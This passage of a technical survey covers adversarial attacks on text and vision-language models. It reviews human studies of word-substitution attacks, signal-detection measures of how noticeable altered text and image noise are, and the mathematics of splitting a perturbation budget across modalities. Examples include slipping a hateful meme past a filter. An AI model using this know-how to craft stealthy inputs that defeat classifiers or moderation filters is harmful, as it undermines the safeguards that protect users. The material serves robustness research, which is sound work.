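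Hauser and colleagues found far worse quality when they asked about individual replacements. They showed online workers short fragments with the changed word highlighted and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 whether the change preserved the meaning. BERT-Attack's replacements averaged 2.55, and only 7% scored above 5, which meant "somewhat agree". TextFooler's averaged 3.47, with 24% above 5.

This disagreement comes at least partly from how researchers ask the question. Someone who rates two long texts for similarity may not examine the few words that differ. Morris and colleagues noticed the same problem and recommend asking raters directly whether the changes preserve the meaning.

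Hauser and colleagues then estimated how many complete attacks preserve meaning. If a share $q$ of single replacements is acceptable, the replacements are all acceptable in roughly $q^i$ of the attacks that make $i$ of them. For BERT-Attack, where $q$ is 0.07, that share is 7% with one replacement and about 0.5% with two. After averaging over the number of words each attack changed, they concluded that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning.

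Most joint attacks replace only one word, so the estimate for them stays at 7%. Even that may be too low for attacks with stricter limits, because the version of BERT-Attack that Hauser and colleagues tested required a similarity of only 0.2 and could replace up to 40% of the words.

### What stricter limits cost the attacker

Morris and colleagues tested how well TextFooler would work if its texts had to satisfy human judges. With the original attack, judges thought 57% of the altered film-review sentences and 18.6% of the real ones were computer-altered. Dyrmishi and colleagues later found similar rates with many more attacks. TextFooler's ratings for preserved meaning averaged 3.28 out of 5 across three datasets, below the 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues considered the minimum.

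They then used human ratings to set new limits. They raised the minimum similarity between the old word and the new one from 0.5 to 0.9. They required a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, measured with a BERT-based encoder instead of USE. They also used LanguageTool to reject any swap that added a detectable grammar error.

The average rating for meaning of altered film-review sentences rose from 3.37 to 4.18, and judges could tell them from real ones only 58.8% of the time, down from 69.2%. But the attack's success rate on those sentences fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. Across all five datasets, it fell by 71 to 88 percentage points.

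Morris and colleagues also removed the limits one at a time to see which mattered most. The attack success rate on film-review sentences went back up to 52.9% without the word-similarity limit. It was 28.7% without the sentence-similarity limit and only 11.6% without the grammar check.

Word similarity can catch bad substitutions that sentence similarity misses. It uses word embeddings designed to keep antonyms apart, and Chiang and Lee found that it separates antonyms from true synonyms almost perfectly. It is only modestly better than guessing at rejecting synonyms for the wrong sense of a word, so it might still accept "club" for "bat".

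Stricter limits also make an attack more likely to replace a word with another form of the same word. In texts from the tightened attack, Chiang and Lee often found changes that LanguageTool had not flagged, such as "Vote" to "Voted" in a headline about a recall vote. The limits had removed most changes of meaning, but the remaining substitutions introduced grammatical errors that a reader would notice.

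Herel and colleagues took a different approach and built a new encoder from classifiers trained on labelled text. It gave "good" and "bad" a similarity of 0.63, and "good" and "tasty" 0.95. They then counted only successes where people agreed that the meaning was the same:

| Texts | Similarity check | Success rate | Success rate after human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | USE | 96.4% | 41.5% |
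| Film-review sentences | New encoder | 89.0% | 61.4% |
| Yelp reviews | USE | 90.5% | 7.2% |
| Yelp reviews | New encoder | 87.4% | 36.7% |

All four rows are for TextFooler. The new encoder helped a lot, but several of its classifiers were trained on opinions and emotions, so it may be worse at detecting a change in what a picture should contain.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent attacks have the same problem. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) extended an attack that takes replacements from a masked language model and can delete words. Against a fact-checking model trained to resist attacks, the attack succeeded essentially every time, and its texts had an average automatic similarity score of 0.84 out of 1. Human judges in a 2024 competition rated a sample of its texts and found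 that only 7% kept the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Nearly all the texts in the sample targeted the resistant model, which may have forced the attack to make more drastic changes.

Large language models seem to judge meaning better than the older measures do. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two people and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged whether 150 altered texts still meant the same as the originals. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.680 and 0.639 between the model and each of the two people, and 0.634 between the two people. The model therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, although the people often disagreed about meaning.

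Most attacks also score poorly when language models judge them. In *LBA* (2026), GPT-4o assessed film reviews altered by five word-level attacks. The best of the five scored 66.2% for keeping the label consistent and 38.0% for fluency. GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the original reviews correctly.

Research on how people perceive adversarial text is limited, according to *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026), which examines attacks that use the layout and styling of text.

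### From reviews to captions and questions

Most of the human evidence comes from reviews and news. A film review can lose much of its meaning and still be clearly positive, so its sentiment label is easy to preserve. In a caption, almost every noun describes something that should be visible in the image, so a word swap that would be valid in a review can easily be invalid. Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants labelled 71.86% of altered texts correctly, and the rate for captions is therefore probably lower.

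The effect of changing a word is harder to predict in questions about pictures. Changing "table" to "desk" in a question about colour may leave the answer the same, but changing "colour" to "shade" might call for a more precise answer.

Changes are also harder to hide in short texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues used texts of up to 50 words, but questions in VQAv2 average about six, so a reader can check every word in a few seconds. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) found that synonym swaps in academic papers were hard to spot even for readers who knew that someone had tampered with the text, but those readers had whole papers to search.

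On the other hand, a short text gives the reader less context that could clash with the new word. "A man swings a club in the park" looks natural to anyone who hasn't seen the photograph.

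## Why a changed word and pixel noise are judged differently

Someone checking a captioned photograph for tampering may be unable to see the noise in the image. They can read every word of the caption, but have to decide whether anyone would have written it.

### Too faint to see, or plain to read

An attacker can shrink pixel noise until nobody notices it, because a person's impression of the same picture varies slightly from one look to the next, and people can't distinguish a smaller change from that variation. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022), 50 people saw pairs of images and said whether the two were completely identical. With a weak perturbation, they were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

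Unlike pixel noise, a changed word can't be too faint to see, because readers can always tell "bat" from "club". It goes unnoticed only if it is plausible, which depends on the sentence around it and on what the reader knows. Zooming in or raising the contrast may reveal noise in a photograph, but rereading a caption won't reveal a plausible swap. Comparing the caption with the photograph might reveal the swap, but it won't make pixel noise easier to see.

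Some attacks do not account for this difference. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) caps the image change at 8/255 and the text change at a distance of 0.5 in embedding space, and describes both limits as ensuring imperceptibility. That is doubtful even for the image, since many viewers flagged noise at 8/255 in earlier tests. It makes little sense for text, because a prompt that a person can read has to consist of real words, and a replacement with a very similar embedding is still a visibly different word.

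### Which change alters the correct answer

A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after faint noise is added. The original answer stays correct, so a model that changes its answer has made a mistake. Substituting a word in the text can change the correct answer, so a model that then changes its answer may be right to do so.

Hateful memes are a good example because their meaning often depends on the combination of picture and words. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) describes a dataset of more than 10,000 memes from Facebook AI that includes "benign confounders", memes in which a minimal change to the text or the image has flipped the correct label, for example from hateful to harmless. An attack that swaps one word to get a hateful meme past a filter may produce such a confounder, in which case the filter would be right to let it through. Changing the image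 can also flip the label, but only if the change affects what the picture shows, which faint noise doesn't.

Pixel changes aren't always meaningless to people, though. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), 200 people tried to guess how a machine had misclassified handwritten digits distorted by an attack, and 89% of them did better than chance. The distortions were visible and the digits were simple, so the result may not extend to faint noise in photographs.

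Researchers can ask people whether an attack has changed the correct answer. In a small experiment in *Measuring CLEVRness* (2022), people saw a question with a scene before and after an attack, and said whether the answer was the same for both. They recognised 91% of the cases where the answer had stayed the same and 95% of those where it had changed. That attack altered the scene, but the same check would work for a question with a replaced word.

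### Alone or beside the original

An observer can find any changed word by comparing the text with the original, but participants in Laidlaw and colleagues' study mostly did not notice noise at 2/255 when they compared images in the same way.

Seeing the original text can also change which attack looks best. In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants reported the fewest grammar errors for BERT-Attack when they could not see the originals and the most when they could. CLARE, another attack that uses a masked language model, went from the highest rate of the nine attacks (53.8%) to the lowest (16.4%). Dyrmishi and colleagues warn against comparing percentages across the two settings, but this reversal is based on rankings within each setting.

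The person checking a joint attack may not have the original text, but may have an image to compare the text with. *Adversarial Robustness of Visual Dialog* (2022) measured how much the image matters by asking online workers to rate, from 1 to 4, whether an altered question still meant the same as the original. The average rating was 3.564 without the image and 3.518 with it.

The gap is tiny, perhaps because the replacements were often true synonyms, such as "big church" for "large church". A picture would probably matter more for a swap like "club" for "bat". The workers also saw both versions of the question, so the experiment doesn't show how often someone who has never seen the original would notice a changed word because of the picture.

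### Measuring both with signal detection

Comparing the stealth of a changed word with that of pixel noise requires a measure that works for both. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, provides one. It assumes that some inputs seem stranger to the observer than others. Ratings of how strange unaltered inputs seem form one bell curve, and those for altered inputs form another, shifted towards greater strangeness. The observer flags any input that seems stranger than some cutoff.

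The sensitivity index $d'$ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. If $H$ is the share of altered inputs that people flag and $F$ the share of unaltered ones, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into the matching position on a standard bell curve. A $d'$ of 0 means that people can't tell the two kinds of input apart. The index separates how well people can tell them apart from how ready they are to call something altered.

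Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants flagged 60.33% of altered texts and 21.43% of originals, so $d' = 0.26 - (-0.79) = 1.05$. For images, $d'$ in Zhao and colleagues' first study is $-0.60 - (-1.48) = 0.88$ at a cap of 8/255 and $-0.20 - (-2.05) = 1.85$ at 16/255. Neither study reports $d'$, so these values come from applying the formula to their published rates. The last column below shows how often an observer with that sensitivity could be right if half the inputs were altered and they chose the best cutoff.

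| Altered input | Altered flagged | Unaltered flagged | $d'$ | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, all nine attacks | 60.33% | 21.43% | 1.05 | 70% |
| Text, least suspected attack (FGA) | 46.5% | 21.43% | 0.70 | 64% |
| Text, most suspected attack (PSO) | 68.5% | 21.43% | 1.27 | 74% |
| Image noise, 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.88 | 67% |
| Image noise, 16/255 | 42% | 2.0% | 1.85 | 82% |

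The $d'$ values indicate that image noise at 16/255 was easier to detect than the altered text, even though people flagged the altered texts more often. The image viewers were much more cautious than the readers and hardly ever flagged a clean image. If they had been as willing to raise false alarms as the readers were, the model predicts that they would have flagged about 86% of the altered images at 16/255 and 54% at 8/255.

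This doesn't establish that one changed word is about as noticeable as noise somewhere between 8/255 and 16/255. The text attacks replaced up to 40% of the words, but most joint attacks replace one. The readers also had a harder distinction to make, because unaltered reviews can be clumsy enough to look computer-altered. And $d'$ is unstable when false alarms are rare. Zhao and colleagues' false-alarm rate at 16/255 varied by about 1.6 percentage points between groups of participants. A rate of 3.6% instead of 2% would lower $d'$ from 1.85 to 1.60, and a rate of 0.4% would raise it to 2.45.

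Instructions also make a big difference. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a survey in which 330 people judged whether bird photographs were perturbed. They detected noise at 8/255 more than 80% of the time, against 27.4% in Zhao and colleagues' study. Their $d'$ must have been higher than 0.88 unless they also flagged almost half of the clean images.

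Those participants had seen an example of heavy noise beforehand, so they knew what to look for. They also saw each photograph five times, once clean and four times with different amounts of noise, so they could compare versions from memory. The attacks and the images differed as well. Since two image studies at the same cap vary this much, a comparison between an image study and a text study can only be rough.

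### Scores that combine both changes

A few researchers have tried to put both changes into one automatic score. Yu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Black-Box Multimodal Attack for Vision-Language Adversary Generation*, used BLIP-2, a vision-language model, to compare the whole altered input with the whole original. They gave BLIP-2 the original image and text together, took the numbers in its last hidden layer as a joint feature vector, did the same for the altered pair, and computed the cosine similarity. With $h$ for the joint features, the score is

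$$s = \cos\big(h(I, T),\, h(I', T')\big)$$

The score barely responds to large changes, although putting pixels and words in the same vector seems to solve the problem of units. The attack, SparseMA, covers square patches of the image with black, white or a pattern of both, and replaces words with near-synonyms. Yu and colleagues tested it with patches of different sizes on a set of social media posts. The similarities below are on a scale where 100 means identical, and text similarity comes from the Universal Sentence Encoder.

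| Patch side in pixels | Pixels changed | SSIM | Text similarity | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.8% | 94.0 | 85.6 | 97.0 |
| 20 | 8.7% | 88.7 | 81.2 | 96.9 |
| 28 | 12.8% | 85.1 | 79.7 | 96.7 |
| 32 | 15.5% | 82.7 | 77.1 | 95.5 |

From the smallest patches to the largest, SSIM fell by 11.3 points and text similarity by 8.5, but the joint score fell by only 1.5. Most of that drop came with the last increase in patch size. Between patches of 8 and 28 pixels, the share of changed pixels more than quadrupled, but the joint score moved by only 0.3. Yu and colleagues say that the patches are visible, so a score of 97 doesn't mean that nobody would notice them.

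This is likely because BLIP-2 learned from captioned images, which favors features that capture what a picture shows. A black square on a patch of grass doesn't change that. The joint score may therefore be a reasonable check that the content has survived, but it is a poor measure of stealth.

It also lacks a reference point, such as the score two unrelated posts would get. In Yu and colleagues' main comparison of five attacks on three models and three datasets, all 45 joint scores lie between 94.0 and 99.2. A two-point gap would matter much more if unrelated posts scored 90 than if they scored 20.

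Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco (2026), in *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models*, combine separate measures instead. Their score multiplies the damage to the model's performance by a stealth weight, which is 1 minus the average size of the changes. They measure the image change as 1 minus a multi-scale version of SSIM, and the text change as the number of edits relative to the length of the text. Losing 0.1 of image similarity therefore lowers the stealth weight as much as editing 10% of the text. They acknowledge that the two budgets aren't equivalent and that other weights could change their comparisons.

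The averaging causes another problem because it covers only the modalities the attack changed. Suppose a text-only attack edits 30% of the prompt, which gives a stealth weight of 0.70. If the attacker adds an image change too small to measure, the average drops from 0.30 to 0.15 and the weight rises to 0.85. The attack now rates as stealthier, even though the text is as conspicuous as before. Joint attacks therefore have a built-in advantage in the stealth weight.

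Signal detection avoids this. If the image and the text give independent clues and the observer weighs them in the best possible way, the sensitivity to the pair is

$$d'_{\text{joint}} = \sqrt{(d'_{\text{image}})^2 + (d'_{\text{text}})^2}$$

Under this model, an extra change can never make an attack harder to notice. With 0.88 for the image and 1.05 for the text, the joint value is 1.37, higher than either alone. Real observers may do worse if they concentrate on one modality, or better if the altered word clashes with the picture, because they can notice the clash only when they see both.

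### What a joint human study would need

A study could test this by showing people image-text pairs in four versions: both original, only the image altered, only the text altered, and both altered. Each participant would see only one version of any pair, so they couldn't compare versions from memory as in the bird survey. They would first do the task, such as answering the question about the picture, and then say whether anything looked altered and where. Asking about tampering first would put them on guard and could change their answers.

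The unaltered pairs would give the false-alarm rate. A separate group could compare altered pairs with their originals, and should also compare some originals with exact copies. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) did this for images, showing each pair of images for five seconds. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) did the same for text, and its workers also rated the similarity of two copies of the same text.

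Participants would need screening for both images and text. *How Real Is Real?* (2024), a proposed framework for studies of altered images, includes a colour-vision test, attention checks and a practice round that participants must pass. It also replaces the yes-or-no question with a scale from -100 (certain the image is unmodified) to +100 (certain it is modified). Language skill matters for the text, since readers with professional proficiency in English detected 64.6% of altered texts in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, compared with 54.8% and 57.0% in the other two proficiency groups.

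The study would also have to be large. If people flagged pairs at rates like those for text, it would need roughly 1,400 judgements of altered pairs and 1,400 of unaltered pairs for each $d'$ value to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 between two values. It would need more if each person judged many pairs. *How Real Is Real?* recommends at least 600 participants, plus 90 in reserve, for every combination of attack and model.

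No published study appears to meet this standard. Yin and colleagues ran a human evaluation of their joint attack, but they showed workers the original images and questions with the answers the model gave after the attack. The workers judged 287 of 650 answers definitely wrong. This confirms many of the model's errors but does not test whether people would notice the changes to the images and questions.

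Weissl and colleagues came closest, collecting 2,976 assessments from online workers who saw the altered image with the exact prompt the model had received. Workers either drew boxes around the named objects or rejected the case because the image or prompt was unclear. They accepted 60.2% to 75.9% of cases, depending on the model under attack. In the accepted cases, their boxes matched the correct ones much better than the models' boxes did.

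This is evidence that many altered pairs remain usable, but people can do a task with an input that is obviously damaged. The changes included fog, blur and misspelled words, and the workers never had to say whether anything looked altered. Apart from two attention checks, all cases in each set were altered, so it's unclear how many ordinary pairs the workers would have rejected. A third of the cases were joint attacks, but the published acceptance rates combine them with the image-only and text-only attacks, so they can't show whether a pair with two small changes is harder or easier to accept than a pair with one larger change.

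## The mathematics of dividing a budget

Suppose an attacker has chosen a unit for measuring image changes and another for measuring text changes. The best way to divide the budget then depends on how strongly the model reacts to one unit of each, and on how the budget combines the two amounts.

### Vulnerability as a slope

For small changes, the loss behaves almost like a straight line. If $\delta_I$ is the change to the pixels and $\delta_T$ the change to the text's embedding, then

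$$L(I + \delta_I,\, T + \delta_T) \approx L(I, T) + \nabla_I L \cdot \delta_I + \nabla_T L \cdot \delta_T$$

where $\nabla_I L$ and $\nabla_T L$ are the gradients of the loss for the image and the text. This first-order approximation takes the slope at the original input and ignores any bend in the loss further out. It works with the embedding because nobody can add a small number to a word.

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) showed that the most a change of a given size can raise the loss is, to first order, that size times the dual norm of the gradient. The dual norm is the sum of the gradient's absolute values for an $\ell_\infty$ cap and the gradient's ordinary length for a cap on the 2-norm. Goodfellow and colleagues' $\varepsilon m n$ is the same rule for a linear function, because $mn$ is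 the sum of the absolute weights.

Let $g_I$ and $g_T$ be the dual norms for the image and the text, which measure how vulnerable each modality is, and let $a_I$ and $a_T$ be the amounts of change. The best joint attack then raises the loss by about

$$\Delta L \approx g_I a_I + g_T a_T$$

The examples below use $g_I = 3$ and $g_T = 1$, so a unit of image change does three times as much damage as a unit of text change. These numbers are only illustrative, and in some models the text is more vulnerable than the image.

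### Three ways to limit the total

Most joint attacks cap the image and text perturbations separately, so whoever sets the caps also decides how the budget is divided. A larger perturbation to one modality doesn't reduce the amount allowed for the other, so the attacker uses both caps in full. With caps of 1 each, the loss rises by $3 + 1 = 4$.

A summed budget requires $a_I + a_T \le 1$. Moving a small amount $s$ from the text to the image always raises the loss by $(g_I - g_T)s = 2s$, so the attacker should give the whole budget to the image. The loss then rises by 3, compared with 2 for an equal split.

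A joint Euclidean budget requires $a_I^2 + a_T^2 \le 1$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$g_I a_I + g_T a_T \le \sqrt{g_I^2 + g_T^2}\,\sqrt{a_I^2 + a_T^2}$$

and the two sides are equal only when the amounts are proportional to the vulnerabilities. The best amounts are about 0.95 for the image and 0.32 for the text, and the loss rises by $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. The text gets a share because small amounts of it cost very little. Starting from an image-only attack, a text change of 0.1 reduces the amount left for the image only from 1 to 0.995.

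| Budget | Best amounts (image, text) | Loss increase | Image only | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate caps of 1 | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Sum of at most 1 | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Euclidean, at most 1 | (0.95, 0.32) | 3.16 | 3 | 2.83 |

Separate caps give the largest rise in loss only because two caps of 1 allow more total change. With caps of 0.5 each, the loss would rise by 2.

The relative gain from attacking both modalities, rather than only the more vulnerable one, depends on the ratio $r$ of the smaller vulnerability to the larger. It is $r$ under equal separate caps, $\sqrt{1 + r^2} - 1$ under a Euclidean budget and zero under a summed budget. In the example, these gains are 33%, 5% and 0%. The Euclidean gain would be 41% if the two modalities were equally vulnerable and 0.5% if one were ten times as vulnerable as the other.

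The right kind of budget depends on how changes are detected. Separate caps suit a system in which one program checks images and another checks text, each with its own threshold. A Euclidean budget suits an observer who optimally combines independent clues from both, because the joint $d'$ is then the square root of the sum of the squared image and text $d'$ values. The Euclidean budget also requires $d'$ to grow in proportion to the change. In Zhao and colleagues' image study, doubling the cap roughly doubled $d'$.

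### When a mixture beats the better single change

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied an attacker who divides a budget between two kinds of change to the same image. The attacker uses a fraction $\beta$ of the full allowance for one kind and $1 - \beta$ of the full allowance for the other. They proved that if both kinds are pixel noise, limited by different norms, no mixture fools a linear classifier on an image where each kind alone fails at its full allowance. The proof extends to models that are linear near the image.

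By contrast, Tramèr and Boneh proved that, in a simple statistical model of the data, mixing pixel noise with a small rotation and shift is stronger than the better pure attack, even against a linear classifier. Noise damages a linear classifier in exact proportion to the noise budget, so a mixture can be stronger only if some fraction of the rotation budget does more than that fraction of the damage done by the full rotation budget.

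They then tested classifiers that they had trained on the strongest pure attack for each image:

| Images | Changes | Accuracy, better pure attack | Accuracy, mixtures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Noise and rotation | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | Noise and rotation | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | Two kinds of noise | 61.1% | 58.0% |

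The results roughly match the theory, although they come from small image classifiers. They are relevant to joint attacks because replacing a word, like rotating an image, may not cause damage in proportion to any measure of the change's size.

The image and text effects may also fail to add up. In a fused model, a pixel change might do more damage once a word has changed. An extra term can represent this:

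$$\Delta L \approx g_I a_I + g_T a_T + k\, a_I a_T$$

If $k$ is positive, the changes reinforce each other. Under a summed budget of 1, splitting the budget is best when $k$ exceeds the difference between the vulnerabilities, which is 2 in the example. With $k = 4$, the best split is 0.75 for the image and 0.25 for the text, which raises the loss by 3.25, compared with 3 for the image alone.

If $k$ is negative, the image and text changes weaken each other's effect. With separate caps of 1 and $k$ below $-1$, using both caps in full would do less damage than changing only the image. *Band Together* (2026) describes a conflict of some kind in attacks on recommender systems, where image and text gradients pull in different directions.

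### How large a change the model can withstand

A defender can turn the problem round and ask how large a change must be before it can alter the model's decision. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, derived a guaranteed minimum. They assumed that each modality has its own encoder and that a linear classifier adds up the results. Let $y$ be the correct class and $j$ its closest rival. Each modality $m$ has three quantities:

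- The margin $\zeta_m$ is how far the modality's representation lies on the correct side of its own boundary between $y$ and $j$.
- The integration factor $c_m$ is how much a unit of that margin counts in the final decision.
- The Lipschitz constant $\tau_m$ is the most that the margin can change for one unit of change in the input.

With $\beta$ for a constant difference between the two classes' scores, the smallest change that can bring the model to a tie, $P(x)$, satisfies

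$$P(x) \ge \frac{c_1\zeta_1 + c_2\zeta_2 + \beta}{\sqrt{(c_1\tau_1)^2 + (c_2\tau_2)^2}}$$

The numerator is the correct class's lead over its rival. Yang and colleagues call the product $\eta_m = c_m\tau_m$ a vulnerability indicator. It is an upper bound on how fast a change to modality $m$ can reduce the lead, so it is a worst-case version of $g$. They measure the size of the change with a joint 2-norm, and their proof uses the same Cauchy–Schwarz step as the Euclidean budget above.

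If the attacker changes only one modality, the numerator stays the same and the denominator shrinks to that modality's $\eta_m$. With a lead of 3 and indicators of 3 and 1, no joint change smaller than $3/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.95$ can alter the decision. This guaranteed distance rises to 1 if the attacker changes only the more vulnerable modality and to 3 if they change only the other. Leaving the less vulnerable modality unchanged therefore raises the guaranteed distance by only about 5%, which is why attacking one modality can be nearly as effective as attacking both.

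Yang and colleagues attribute such imbalances to training. If one modality is enough to classify most training examples correctly, the model learns little from the other. The preferred modality gets a large integration factor, and if its margin is also easy to change, its indicator accounts for most of the denominator. The neglected modality develops only a small margin, which also reduces the lead.

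They tested this on Kinetics-Sounds, a set of ten-second video clips showing 31 kinds of human action. The table gives the accuracy of a model with ordinary joint training.

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pictures and sound, no attack | 64.3% |
| Pictures missing | 48.0% |
| Sound missing | 23.0% |
| PGD attack on the pictures | 61.6% |
| PGD attack on the sound, same size | 11.0% |

The model relied mainly on sound, and attacking the sound did far more damage, which fits the theory well. But Yang and colleagues ran their joint attacks at half the size, so the tests don't show how much an equally large joint attack would have added.

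Their one image-text test used Food101, a set of food photographs with accompanying text. Accuracy was 82.2% on complete inputs, 78.3% without the image and only 5.0% without the text. They attacked only the image, because PGD needs an input that can change continuously. Accuracy fell to 72.8%, lower than with no image at all, so a modality the model barely needs can still be useful to an attacker. The theory suggests that the text would have been a better target if its margin was at all easy to change, but they didn't test this.

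The original bound covers only models that combine the modalities at the end, but Yang and colleagues extended it to earlier fusion. There, a change to the image can affect the text's margin too, so the image's indicator becomes the sum of the effects on both margins. *Multimodal Negative Learning* (2025) adapts the bound to models that weight each modality's prediction. *SAGG* (2026) gives a similar guarantee, in which the safe distance is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\sum_m L_m^2}$, where $L_m$ is the Lipschitz constant of modality $m$.

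All these results are lower limits, so they guarantee that smaller changes fail but not that larger ones succeed. *Beyond Lipschitz* (2026) warns that a Lipschitz constant can be too coarse a measure of robustness, since it describes the steepest response anywhere in a region. The 5% difference in the example is between two guarantees, and the sizes of the changes an attacker would actually need could differ by more or less.

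### Moving budget to the more vulnerable modality

In *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used the first-order formula to divide a budget in practice. Their main aim was a training method, VARMAT, but they first built an attack that moves budget towards the more vulnerable modalities. The attack changes features, the numbers that represent each modality inside the model, not the raw inputs.

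Each modality's basic cap is a fraction $\lambda$ of the size of its features, $\|x_m\|$. The attack multiplies this cap by a weight $w_m$, and the weights add up to 1. To first order, the loss then rises by

$$\Delta L \approx \lambda \sum_m \|\nabla_{x_m} L\|\, \|x_m\|\, w_m$$

The feature norm appears because a modality with larger features gets a larger cap. The attack sets the weights as follows:

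1. Run the model on the input and compute the gradient of the loss for each modality's features.
2. Multiply each modality's gradient norm by its feature norm to get a vulnerability score.
3. Divide each score by the sum of all the scores, which gives normalised weights $v_m$.
4. Apply a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive shares adding up to 1.

The softmax has a temperature $T$ that controls how far the shares differ:

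$$w_m = \frac{e^{v_m/T}}{\sum_k e^{v_k/T}}$$

As $T$ approaches zero, the most vulnerable modality receives the whole budget, and as $T$ grows, the shares become equal. Zhang and colleagues used $T = 0.5$ for their main results.

Suppose two modalities have vulnerability scores of 3 and 1. The normalised weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the softmax turns them into

$$\frac{e^{1.5}}{e^{1.5} + e^{0.5}} \approx 0.73 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{1.5} + e^{0.5}} \approx 0.27$$

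The weights add up to 1, so this is a summed budget, and to first order the best split gives everything to one modality. With $\lambda$ set to 1, that would raise the loss by 3. An equal split would raise it by 2 and the softmax weights by 2.46, so the softmax rule achieves slightly less than half of the possible improvement over an equal split.

A temperature of 0.5 also prevents the whole budget from going to one modality. With two modalities, no share can exceed 88%, even if one modality has all the measured vulnerability. With three, the limit is 79%. Spreading the budget may still make sense, because the measured slopes can be wrong for changes of this size.

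### What reallocation achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on CMU-MOSEI, a dataset for recognising sentiment from video, text and audio. The table compares ordinary PGD, which gives each modality an equal share of the budget, with the version that reallocates it. Each percentage is the share of all inputs that the model got right both before and during the attack. The four FGSM rows show models trained with different kinds of fast adversarial training, which uses inputs altered in a single step.

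| Model | $\lambda = 0.2$, equal | $\lambda = 0.2$, reallocated | $\lambda = 0.5$, equal | $\lambda = 0.5$, reallocated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 22.87% | 21.69% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FGSM-RS | 71.53% | 71.40% | 55.76% | 55.12% |
| FGSM-EP | 73.51% | 72.50% | 63.77% | 58.86% |
| FGSM-MEP | 73.21% | 71.63% | 63.79% | 58.65% |
| FGSM-PCO | 72.91% | 70.13% | 61.73% | 53.63% |

At $\lambda = 0.2$, reallocation lowered the FGSM-PCO model's accuracy under attack by 2.8 percentage points and the undefended model's by 1.2, from 22.87% to 21.69%. At $\lambda = 0.5$, it lowered the FGSM-PCO model's accuracy from 61.73% to 53.63%, but ordinary PGD had already reduced the undefended model's accuracy to zero.

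The drop of 8.1 points is also the largest that Zhang and colleagues report for these training methods. They tested the same four methods on two more datasets, one for recognising humour and one that pairs images of digits with spoken digits. At $\lambda = 0.5$, reallocation lowered the accuracy of all twelve trained models, but the median drop was only about 1.8 points. Four of the twelve, all on the digit dataset, already had accuracy below 2% with equal shares, so it could not fall much further.

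Knowing which modality is weaker therefore helped the attacker consistently, but usually only a little. One likely reason for the large drop is that training used equal shares, which may have left one modality less protected than the rest.

### Features and raw inputs

An attacker on a real system usually has to change pixels or words, but many feature changes don't correspond to any possible image or sentence. A feature change also has no appearance, so nobody can judge how stealthy it is.

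Robustness to feature changes can be misleading. Zhang and colleagues trained some models to reduce the vulnerability score. One kept 72.80% accuracy under a feature attack with $\lambda = 0.5$ but only 2.76% when they attacked the raw inputs under the same kind of constraint with $\lambda = 0.1$. They suspect that the model overfitted to the feature attack. The two values of $\lambda$ aren't on the same scale, but a drop that large shows that a low score in feature space doesn't guarantee low vulnerability to input changes.

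### The choice of units

The vulnerability $g$ is the damage per unit of change, so it depends on the unit. Suppose an image change of 8/255 raises the loss by 3 and one replaced word raises it by 1. If the analyst counts each of these as one unit, all of a summed budget should go to the image. If the analyst instead counts an image change of 2/255 as one unit, the image's vulnerability falls to 0.75 and the whole budget should go to the text, even though the model and the input are the same.

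This problem arises even within one modality. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that a budget must depend on the norm and the number of input values.

Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, addressed a similar difficulty in data on malware, credit applications and spam accounts, where the features have very different scales. They gave each feature its own weight in the norm, based on the data or on expert knowledge. One version allowed larger changes to features that correlated strongly with the correct label, and another fixed the features that the attacker couldn't alter. Models trained with these weighted budgets resisted realistic attacks better than models trained with a uniform budget.

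Likewise, if a unit of change in modality $m$ uses $\omega_m$ of a joint attack's summed budget, the budget should go to the modality with the highest $g_m/\omega_m$, the damage per unit of budget. For a stealthy attack, the natural choice of $\omega_m$ is how much more noticeable a unit of change makes the input, but no published human study measures that for image and text together. Zhang and colleagues measured each change relative to the size of the modality's features. Under this measure, a 10% change in audio features counts the same as a 10% change in text features, whether or not people would notice them equally.

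### Words move in jumps

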